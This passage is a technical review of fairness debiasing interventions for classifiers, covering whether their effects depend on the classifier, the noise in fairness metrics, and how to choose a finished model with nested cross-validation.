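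Four of the 17 methods also act during training. AIF360's prejudice remover, for example, trains its own logistic regression, so applying it to a random forest probably means replacing the forest. The final model would then be the same whichever classifier it replaced, and any difference in effect would come from the gaps the original classifiers started with.

Chen and colleagues tested whether each intervention changed each model, but not whether the changes differed between models. They also treated the 50 values before and the 50 after as separate groups. With so many runs, a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations is statistically significant, so even their significant improvements may be small.

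### Five classifiers behind the same interventions

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) make a more direct comparison in *Through the Data Management Lens*. On Adult, they combined each of their pre- and post-processing interventions with logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest of 40 trees, 33-nearest neighbours and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. The pre-processing interventions included the disparate impact remover and Kamiran and Calders' method, which Islam and colleagues describe as resampling, a technique nearest neighbours can use.

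The balance between accuracy and fairness varied significantly between classifiers after pre-processing but only slightly after post-processing, as expected from how these interventions work. Islam and colleagues suggest that the small variation after post-processing comes from differences in the predicted probabilities.

They show the results for each classifier only in charts and don't test the differences between them. Chance is probably not the main explanation for these differences, since most interventions gave stable results across ten random splits of the Adult dataset. A more serious problem is that they chose each classifier's hyperparameters to maximize accuracy on the original data, then kept them for the debiased data. They conclude that developers should tune the hyperparameters again after pre-processing. Doing so might therefore reduce some of the variation they found.

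### Six classifiers on Adult and COMPAS

Broder and Berton, in *Performance analysis of machine learning algorithms trained on biased data*, applied reweighing and the disparate impact remover to six classifiers: a decision tree, a random forest, naive Bayes, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a neural network. They averaged the results over 30 random seeds. On Adult, only logistic regression's statistical parity difference (SPD) improved greatly after reweighing. On COMPAS, all six classifiers improved, but the tree and the forest improved most, so the classifiers that benefited most differed between the two datasets.

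The result for logistic regression on Adult is doubtful. Before debiasing and with the default cut-off, its accuracy was 73 percent, lower than the 75 or 76 percent from predicting a low income for everyone. The other five classifiers were about 80 percent accurate. The logistic regression probably had different settings, such as extra weight on the rarer class, which may explain its large improvement.

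The other classifiers were unlikely to differ much on Adult because Broder and Berton reduced the dataset to age group, education level, race and sex, which allow only 252 combinations (7 × 9 × 2 × 2). With tens of thousands of people in the data, a tree, a forest and a neural network can all learn a good estimate for most of these combinations. All three had an accuracy of 80.3 percent before debiasing, so they should also respond to reweighing in much the same way.

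The before-and-after comparison is not properly paired either, because Broder and Berton measured the original models on 15 percent of the data and the debiased ones on 30 percent, while keeping the cut-offs from the first stage. Their table of group sizes for the Adult dataset also appears to swap two rows, since it implies 7,080 women instead of 16,192.

The disparate impact remover gave a clearer result on COMPAS, where it made DI more uniform across the six classifiers. That fits what Friedler and colleagues found for the same intervention.

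### A test on psychiatric data

Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health*, came closer to a sound test, though with only two classifiers. They predicted whether psychiatric patients at a hospital in Utrecht would receive benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, after the first two weeks of their stay. The data covered 3,192 admissions, including 1,468 of women. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest with and without reweighing, using each fifth of the data in turn as the test set. They computed the effect within each fold and reported its average and standard deviation.

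Pairing made the comparison far more precise. Across folds, the standard deviation of the unweighted logistic regression's SPD was 0.038, but the standard deviation of the effect on SPD was only 0.014. For the forest, the standard deviations were 0.031 and 0.006.

Reweighing helped both classifiers and hardly changed their balanced accuracy. The effect was larger in the logistic regression on all four metrics. Mosteiro and colleagues didn't test the difference between the classifiers, but their figures allow a rough version of the corrected test:

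| Metric | Effect, logistic regression | Effect, random forest | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | +0.043 | +0.013 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 2.9 |
| DI | +0.075 | +0.034 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 2.5 |
| AOD | +0.043 | +0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 2.4 |
| EOD | +0.042 | +0.014 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 1.2 |

With five folds, the ratio must exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Only the difference for SPD exceeds that, and only slightly. The calculation assumes that the intervention's effects with the two classifiers vary independently from fold to fold. If they tend to rise and fall together, the evidence for classifier dependence is stronger than the table suggests.

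The two classifiers ended with almost the same SPD and AOD. SPD went from −0.110 to −0.066 in the logistic regression and from −0.083 to −0.070 in the forest, and final AOD was −0.003 and −0.004, respectively. The logistic regression started with a larger SPD gap, but it also closed a larger share of that gap, about 39 percent compared with 16 percent for the forest.

### When debiasing fails on new data

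A debiasing method's effect on fairness can vary greatly even when the classifier stays the same. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) used a random forest in all nine main experiments, each on a different dataset. They tested reweighing and two post-processing methods on 100 train-test splits per dataset. None of the three methods improved fairness consistently in every experiment, and results varied widely between splits in nearly all of them. In many splits, the debiased forest was less fair than the original.

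The choice of metric explains some of these failures more simply than chance does. Reweighing is designed to equalize rates of positive predictions, but none of the nine experiments measured those rates. Five measured the gap in false omission rates, the share of negative predictions that are wrong, and the others used false positive rates, false negative rates or the share of positive predictions that are correct. An intervention can achieve its goal without improving any of these measures.

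Agrawal and colleagues attribute the instability to variance and support this with a theorem. In its simplest case, the variance of a gap between two groups' rates, measured on $m$ people, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\pi_u} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\pi_p}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is a group's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome within that group. When one group is small, its term dominates. Moving from two equal groups to a split of 10 and 90 percent, with the same variance in each group, makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

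They also found that the uncertainty in fairness metrics is usually about ten times that in accuracy. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In a test set of 10,000 people, an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of 0.004. If 10 percent of the people belong to a minority and 10 percent of each group have positive labels, the minority contributes only 100 positive cases. Because that number is so small, the standard error of EOD is about 0.048, or 12 times as large, when both groups have true positive rates of 0.7.

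The theorem shows that fairness is hard to measure precisely for a fixed classifier. It doesn't prove that debiasing makes a classifier's predictions less stable. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, however, partial debiasing produced a fairer classifier on new data than full debiasing did in 12 of 27 combinations of experiment and method. An example of partial debiasing is moving the sample weights only part of the way from 1 to their full values.

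Variation of this size can easily look like classifier dependence. Suppose reweighing has the same true effect on EOD in five classifiers, and a researcher measures each effect once with an independent error of 0.03, as in the example with 100 positive cases per group. The gap between the largest and smallest measured effects will average 0.07, or about 0.02 on a test set the size of Adult's. The gap will be smaller if the intervention changes the same people's decisions in every classifier, and larger if retraining adds much variation. The difference of 0.03 in Mosteiro and colleagues' data would therefore be little evidence of classifier dependence if it came from a single small test set.

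### Classifier, dataset, metric and split

Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the factors that affect an intervention's success:

| What varies | Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Good trade-off, or improvement in both fairness and performance | 13% for one version of calibrated equalised odds, 77% for reweighing |
| Fairness metric | Significant improvement | 24% for error rates, 59% for SPD |
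| Classifier | Good trade-off | 27% for random forest, 39% for logistic regression |
| Protected attribute in Adult | Poor trade-off | 8% for race, 15% for sex |

The outcomes differ between rows, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of method clearly matters more than the choice among these seven models. The averages also hide large differences between particular combinations. For example, a method called optimized pre-processing gave the best trade-off in 77 percent of the comparisons on COMPAS by sex and in none on Adult by sex.

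Whether an intervention appears to work can depend on the fairness metric. Changes in average odds difference (AOD) and equal opportunity difference (EOD) had a significant positive correlation in all 56 combinations of task and model, but changes in statistical parity difference (SPD) and EOD did in only 34. In the other 22, a reduction in the gap in positive predictions did not reliably indicate a smaller gap in true positive rates.

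Islam and colleagues' results for logistic regression show how much the dataset matters when the classifier stays the same. The table gives the average DI from five-fold cross-validation. They replace values above 1 with their reciprocals, so 1 is always the best score.

| Intervention | Adult (sex) | COMPAS (race) | German Credit (sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Kamiran and Calders' method | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
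| Disparate impact remover | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Reject option classification | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Kamiran and Calders' method raised DI by 0.52 on Adult but only 0.14 on German Credit, which had much less room for improvement. In the psychiatric data, the effect of reweighing on DI differed by 0.04 between the two classifiers. The comparison is imperfect because the starting gap in the psychiatric data was small, but it suggests that the effect in one dataset is a poor predictor of the effect in another, even for the same classifier.

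On Adult, the same method reduced the gap in true positive rates (EOD) only from 0.09 to 0.04. Its effect would therefore look very large if measured by DI but small if measured by EOD.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks also show that debiasing often fails, but they give less detail about individual classifiers. *FairSelect* (2026) introduces a framework for testing interventions at several stages of development. Individual interventions reduced gaps between subgroups in datasets designed to match their assumptions. Overall, only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, and many had no benefit or widened the gaps. Combining complementary methods generally produced larger average improvements. The paper attributes the variation to the interaction between the method, the model architecture, the dataset and the source of the bias. This claim is stronger than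 saying that the effect depends on the model, because it implies that no classifier responds best to every intervention.

The effects seem more consistent in direction than in size. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compares eight methods on tabular data and finds that all of them tend to raise the unprivileged group's rate of positive predictions and lower the privileged group's. The increase for the unprivileged group was significant in 37.5 percent of tasks with the least effective method and in 84.4 percent with the most effective. Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighing and found a similar pattern across classifiers.

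The settings of a single model can also matter as much as the intervention. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which covers image classifiers and models that combine images with text, reports that most fairness methods did not significantly outperform a carefully tuned ordinary model once predictive performance was taken into account. The learning rate and the optimiser, the procedure that updates a network's weights, affected both fairness and performance, while the network's depth had less influence on fairness. If a benchmark uses the same fixed settings for every model, an improvement attributed to an intervention may therefore be one that ordinary tuning would also have produced.

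## Choosing a classifier when fairness is a goal

A developer has to choose a classifier, an intervention and the settings for both, and each choice can change which of the others works best. It therefore makes more sense to compare finished models, each with its own classifier, intervention and settings, than to choose by the size of an intervention's effect. Effect size favours classifiers that start with a large gap between groups, and only the final model affects applicants.

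### Comparing finished models

1. Choose the fairness metric, the groups and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before training anything.
2. List the combinations of classifier and intervention, including each classifier with no intervention. Leave out any that the law or the available data rule out.
3. Set aside test data and train every combination on the same splits of the rest, tuning the settings separately for each one.
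4. On validation data, discard the models that are not accurate enough and choose the one with the smallest gap among those left.
5. Evaluate that model once on the test data. Report each group's approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate as well as the gap.

Setting a minimum accuracy and then looking for the smallest gap has a parallel in US discrimination law, which can make a firm liable for not adopting a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same business goals. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes the search in this way.

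Suppose a bank's most accurate model without an intervention is right in 86.0 percent of validation cases, and the bank accepts a loss of 2 points, so the minimum accuracy is 84.0 percent. Each cell of this invented table gives a model's accuracy, the size of its SPD in points and, in brackets, the number of points the intervention removed.

| Classifier | No intervention | Reweighing | Disparate impact remover | Exponentiated gradient |
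|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.5%, 26 | 83.2%, 7 (19) | 82.9%, 12 (14) | 82.4%, 8 (18) |
| Random forest | 85.0%, 15 | 84.6%, 11 (4) | 83.0%, 9 (6) | 81.8%, 2 (13) |
| Gradient boosting | 86.0%, 18 | 85.3%, 12 (6) | 83.6%, 9 (9) | 84.4%, 5 (13) |

Reweighing the logistic regression has the largest effect, 19 points. The random forest with exponentiated gradient has the smallest final gap, but its accuracy is more than 2 points below the minimum. The bank should choose gradient boosting with exponentiated gradient, which has the smallest gap among the models that meet the minimum accuracy. The reweighed logistic regression is less accurate and less fair than this model.

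The choice depends on the minimum accuracy. If the bank accepted an accuracy loss of only 1 point, it would choose gradient boosting with reweighing, which has a gap of 12 points. If it accepted a loss of 4.5 points, it would choose the random forest with exponentiated gradient. The procedure sets the minimum first because a bank that sets it after seeing the table can justify several different models.

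In practice, searches also cover a classifier's settings. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search over five settings of a random forest together with an intervention that flips the protected attribute for 10 to 100 percent of the training examples, which makes 13,230 possible combinations. The user then picks from a set of models in which none is both fairer and more accurate than another. In 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the method made significantly fairer predictions than ordinary classifiers, with similar predictive performance. The search compares candidates on validation data and the final models are scored on test data, although according to one sentence in the paper, the search itself uses the test set. If it does, the results are too optimistic.

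The group rates in the last step show how a model narrowed its gap. Saini and colleagues give an example with six people, two in group A and four in group B. The model accepts three members of B before reweighing and one afterwards, and it accepts nobody in A either time. Reweighing reduces the gap in acceptance rates from 75 to 25 percentage points and leaves accuracy at 67 percent, but it doesn't benefit anyone in either group.

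### Why the winner looks fairer than it is

Every gap in the bank's table is an estimate with sampling error. With 1,000 validation applicants in each group and approval rates near 30 percent, the standard error is about 2 points. The model with the smallest measured gap is likely to be one that sampling error made look fairer. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on updating clinical models, describes the same problem for performance scores: the selected candidate's score is the highest of many noisy scores, and its bias can grow with the number of candidates.

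A rough formula gives the size of the problem. Suppose $K$ models all have the same true gap $g$, and their measured gaps have normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. The smallest measured gap is then, on average,

$$g - c_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 models, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If every model has a true gap of 10 points and $\sigma$ is 2, the winner appears to have these gaps:

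| Models compared | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 6.8 |

The second column of gaps is more realistic, because models tested on the same people tend to make similar errors. Chance also affects which models meet the minimum accuracy. The bank's chosen model exceeds the 84 percent minimum by 0.4 points, but the standard error of accuracy on 2,000 people is about 0.8 points, so the model's true accuracy could easily be below the minimum.

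*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* sorts debiased image classifiers into categories by whether each group does better or worse than under a well-tuned ordinary model. The category on validation data matched the one on test data in only a little over half of the cases. One method, DFR, appeared to improve performance for both groups on all seven validation sets but did so on only two of the seven test sets.

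A related problem is *fairness overfitting*, which *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) defines using the difference between a model's unfairness in the whole population and in its training data. Evaluating a model on validation data reveals this overfitting, but choosing among many models on the same data creates a new bias.

### Nested cross-validation

A test set that plays no part in the choice gives an unbiased estimate for the winner. If there are too few people to set aside a large test set, nested cross-validation lets everyone take a turn in the test data. With five outer and five inner folds, it works like this:

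1. Divide the people into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining four-fifths into five inner folds. Use ordinary cross-validation on these to compare all the candidates and choose a winner by the rule fixed in advance.
3. Train the winner on the whole four-fifths and predict the outcomes of the people in the outer fold.
4. Repeat this for the other four outer folds, making a new choice each time.
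5. Calculate the gap, accuracy and group error rates from the outer predictions.

The people in an outer fold have no influence on which model is chosen to classify them, so if that model won the inner comparison partly by luck, the luck doesn't affect the final estimate. This works only if everything learned from data is learned from the training part alone, which means recalculating the sample weights, feature repair, standardisation and cut-offs in each fold.

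Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how much this matters by creating datasets whose features were unrelated to the class. Each had 6,000 features and 40 samples in two equal classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50 percent. When they tuned a support vector machine by cross-validation, the cross-validated error of the best settings was below 30 percent in 38 percent of the datasets. Nested cross-validation gave estimates very close to the error on independent data. Varma and Simon measured prediction error, but the same argument applies to a fairness gap.

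The outer result describes the selection procedure, because the procedure may select a different model in each outer fold. To get a model to deploy, the developer runs the selection once more on all the data and uses the outer result as the estimate of how well that model will do (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026). If the procedure selects four different classifiers across the five outer folds, the data don't clearly favour any of them.

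The main cost is computing time. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $L$ candidates, the number of models to train is

$$K_o(K_i L + 1)$$

If the bank tries ten settings for each of its 12 combinations, nested cross-validation requires training 5 × (5 × 120 + 1) = 3,005 models, and exponentiated gradient trains many classifiers for each of its models. Nesting adds little if the developer fixed every choice in advance or has a large test set and uses it only once. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues more broadly that ordinary cross-validation is usually good enough for picking a classifier. That can be true even when the selected classifier's score is too optimistic, since the same bias may affect all the candidates. But a bank that reports its model's fairness to a regulator needs an accurate estimate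 of that fairness as well as a good classifier.

An average gap also doesn't show the risk of an unusually bad result. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, estimate that risk with a nested bootstrap. They draw a random sample of people with replacement and split it into training and validation data. They then resample the training data many times, train a model on each version and measure its fairness on the validation data. Repeating the whole process gives a distribution of fairness and accuracy, which a developer can use to estimate how often the procedure produces an unacceptable model. Sampling with replacement duplicates some people, and if copies of the same person end up in both the training and validation data, a classifier that memorises its training data will look better than it is.

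### How tuning and retraining change fairness

A difference that a developer attributes to a classifier or an intervention may come partly from its settings. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, the better optimiser depended on the dataset, with SGD working well for celebrity photographs and Adam for skin images. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), which studies training with added noise to protect privacy, reports that settings with similar performance can differ considerably in fairness. Tuning for performance reliably improved performance but not always fairness, and on one employment dataset it did not improve any fairness metric.

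A developer has to search for hyperparameters separately for each dataset, with fairness as one of the goals. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found no evidence that any hyperparameter choice is fair or unfair in general. For logistic regression, the settings that mattered depended on how the features in the dataset influence one another.

Even the random seed can affect a model's fairness. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) points out that models with the same error rate can spread their errors over people in different ways, so a company can probably find a model that is as accurate as its current one but less discriminatory. Hays and colleagues propose continuing this search as long as the expected reduction in disparity from training one more model is worth the cost. Their algorithm calculates an upper limit on that reduction that holds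 with high probability. On public credit and housing data, after about 60 models each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. In several cases, fewer than ten models were enough.

Searching for a less discriminatory model can produce a real improvement. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) found statistically significant reductions in disparity on the Adult dataset for every type of model and search method it tested. But a search can also increase the chance of rejecting the model that would be least discriminatory on new data, so a rejected model that shows less disparity in later data does not prove that the developer searched in bad faith.

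Selecting a fairer model sometimes reduces disparity too little or loses too much precision. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) chose among existing models with fairness as one of the criteria, without any other intervention. In several policy problems, this greatly reduced precision. In one about the mental health of jail inmates, the average disparity was still 1.27 after a large loss of precision, where 1 would be parity. In another about housing safety, selection did not reduce the disparity. Selection can't produce a fair model if none of the candidates is fair, which is a reason to include models with debiasing interventions among them.

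### Choosing for accuracy and then setting thresholds

A simpler approach is to choose the most accurate classifier and then set a separate cut-off for each group. The best evidence for this is Cruz and Hardt's comparison, in which cut-offs on the most accurate model matched or beat every alternative. The developer can compare classifiers on accuracy, which is much less noisy than fairness, and can change the permitted gap between groups later without retraining.

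Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, provide further support. They applied three methods that aim for equal true and false positive rates. On COMPAS, the original neural network had an accuracy of 73.9 percent and gaps of about 25 points in both rates. All three methods reduced both gaps to 4 points or less, but the loss of accuracy differed greatly:

| Method | COMPAS | Dutch census | Adult |
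|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 73.9% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Group-specific thresholds | 73.7% | 79.6% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 64.5% | 74.0% | 83.4% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 62.9% | 67.5% | 78.6% |

Thresholds don't always work so well. On Krco and colleagues' bank marketing data, they reduced the gap in true positive rates only from 6.2 to 5.4 points and increased the gap in false positive rates from 2.5 to 3.4 points. On the Adult dataset, they increased the gap in true positive rates from 3.8 to 7.1 points.

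The main objection to thresholds is that they use the protected attribute for every decision. Yang and colleagues note that laws on credit and employment often forbid this. An organisation may also not know each applicant's group, or may not want to treat two people with the same score differently because of their sex or race. A ban also rules out the disparate impact remover and any classifier that takes the attribute as a feature, which leaves methods such as reweighing, massaging and exponentiated gradient. The results of these methods depend on the classifier, so comparing combinations of method and classifier matters most when thresholds can't be used.

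Panero and colleagues object on statistical grounds that post-processing takes the trained model as given, so it can't account for the uncertainty from selecting and training the model. This is a serious problem for someone who buys a finished model. A developer who trains the model can avoid much of it by repeating the whole process, including setting the thresholds, in each round of resampling.

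### Equal scores, different people

Two models with the same accuracy and the same gap between groups can make different decisions about many individuals. To study this, Krco and colleagues applied five methods for equalising approval rates to a neural network on five datasets. They used a framework called FRAME to measure how many decisions each method changed, in which direction and for whom.

On every dataset, fewer than 9 percent of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. A method that changes few decisions keeps this overlap low, however much the other methods agree. On a credit dataset, one method changed 0.4 percent of decisions and another changed 18 percent, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2 percent. On Adult, the methods changed between 9 and 19 percent of decisions, so the overlap could have reached about 45 percent, which makes the low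 overlap there more informative.

The methods' scores were not always close either. On Adult, exponentiated gradient was about 5 points less accurate than the other methods with reported scores. Learned fair representations and reject option classification make a better comparison, with accuracies of 81.7 and 82.3 percent:

| Adult | Women with a positive prediction | Men with a positive prediction |
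|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.8% | 27.9% |
| Learned fair representations | 17.9% | 17.4% |
| Reject option classification | 8.8% | 9.3% |

Both methods nearly equalise the two rates, but the first gives positive predictions to about twice as many people. The second leaves the women's rate unchanged and cuts the men's by two-thirds. The usual metrics barely distinguish the models, but if these were loan decisions, the choice would matter greatly to the applicants and the bank.

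Retraining with the same debiasing method can change who is affected. Learned fair representations changed 11.7 percent of decisions on the Adult dataset in an average run, but only 2.4 percent of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. Thresholds changed decisions for almost the same people each time, partly because Krco and colleagues applied them to a single trained network.

A model with a small overall gap can also have a large gap within part of the population. Among people under about 26 in the Adult dataset, the lower approval rate was consistently less than half the higher one under nearly every method. Krco and colleagues compared interventions rather than classifiers, but a developer can compare any two finished models the same way. When several candidates have similar scores, the group approval rates, the number of changed decisions and the gaps within age groups are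 better reasons to choose one than a half-point difference in SPD.

### Checks for false classifier dependence

Before concluding that an intervention works better in one classifier than another, a developer can rule out the most common errors:

- Confirm that the weights reached the model. Give every positive training example a weight of 0 and retrain. A classifier that uses weights should then predict the negative label for practically everyone.
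- Suspect perfect accuracy. If the positive rates in both groups also equal the base rates, the program has probably scored the true labels.
- Suspect identical results before and after the intervention, in two classifiers, or for two different protected attributes. The usual causes are ignored weights and copied rows.
- Shuffle the weights among the training examples and retrain. They then have no connection to group or label, so any change in the gap shows how much it moves for other reasons.
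- Prepare the data in the same way for every model, before and after the intervention. Narla ran the same law-school data through two programs, one of which kept race as a feature. With gradient boosting and thresholds, the final gap was 0.030 in one and 0.014 in the other.
- Use the same rule for choosing cut-offs in every classifier, and apply it to data that the classifier did not train on.
- Count the people in each group of the test data, and leave out groups too small to measure, such as those with fewer than 30 people.
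- Check that each model is more accurate than one that gives everyone the most common label.
- Repeat the comparison on several splits and test the difference between the effects directly.
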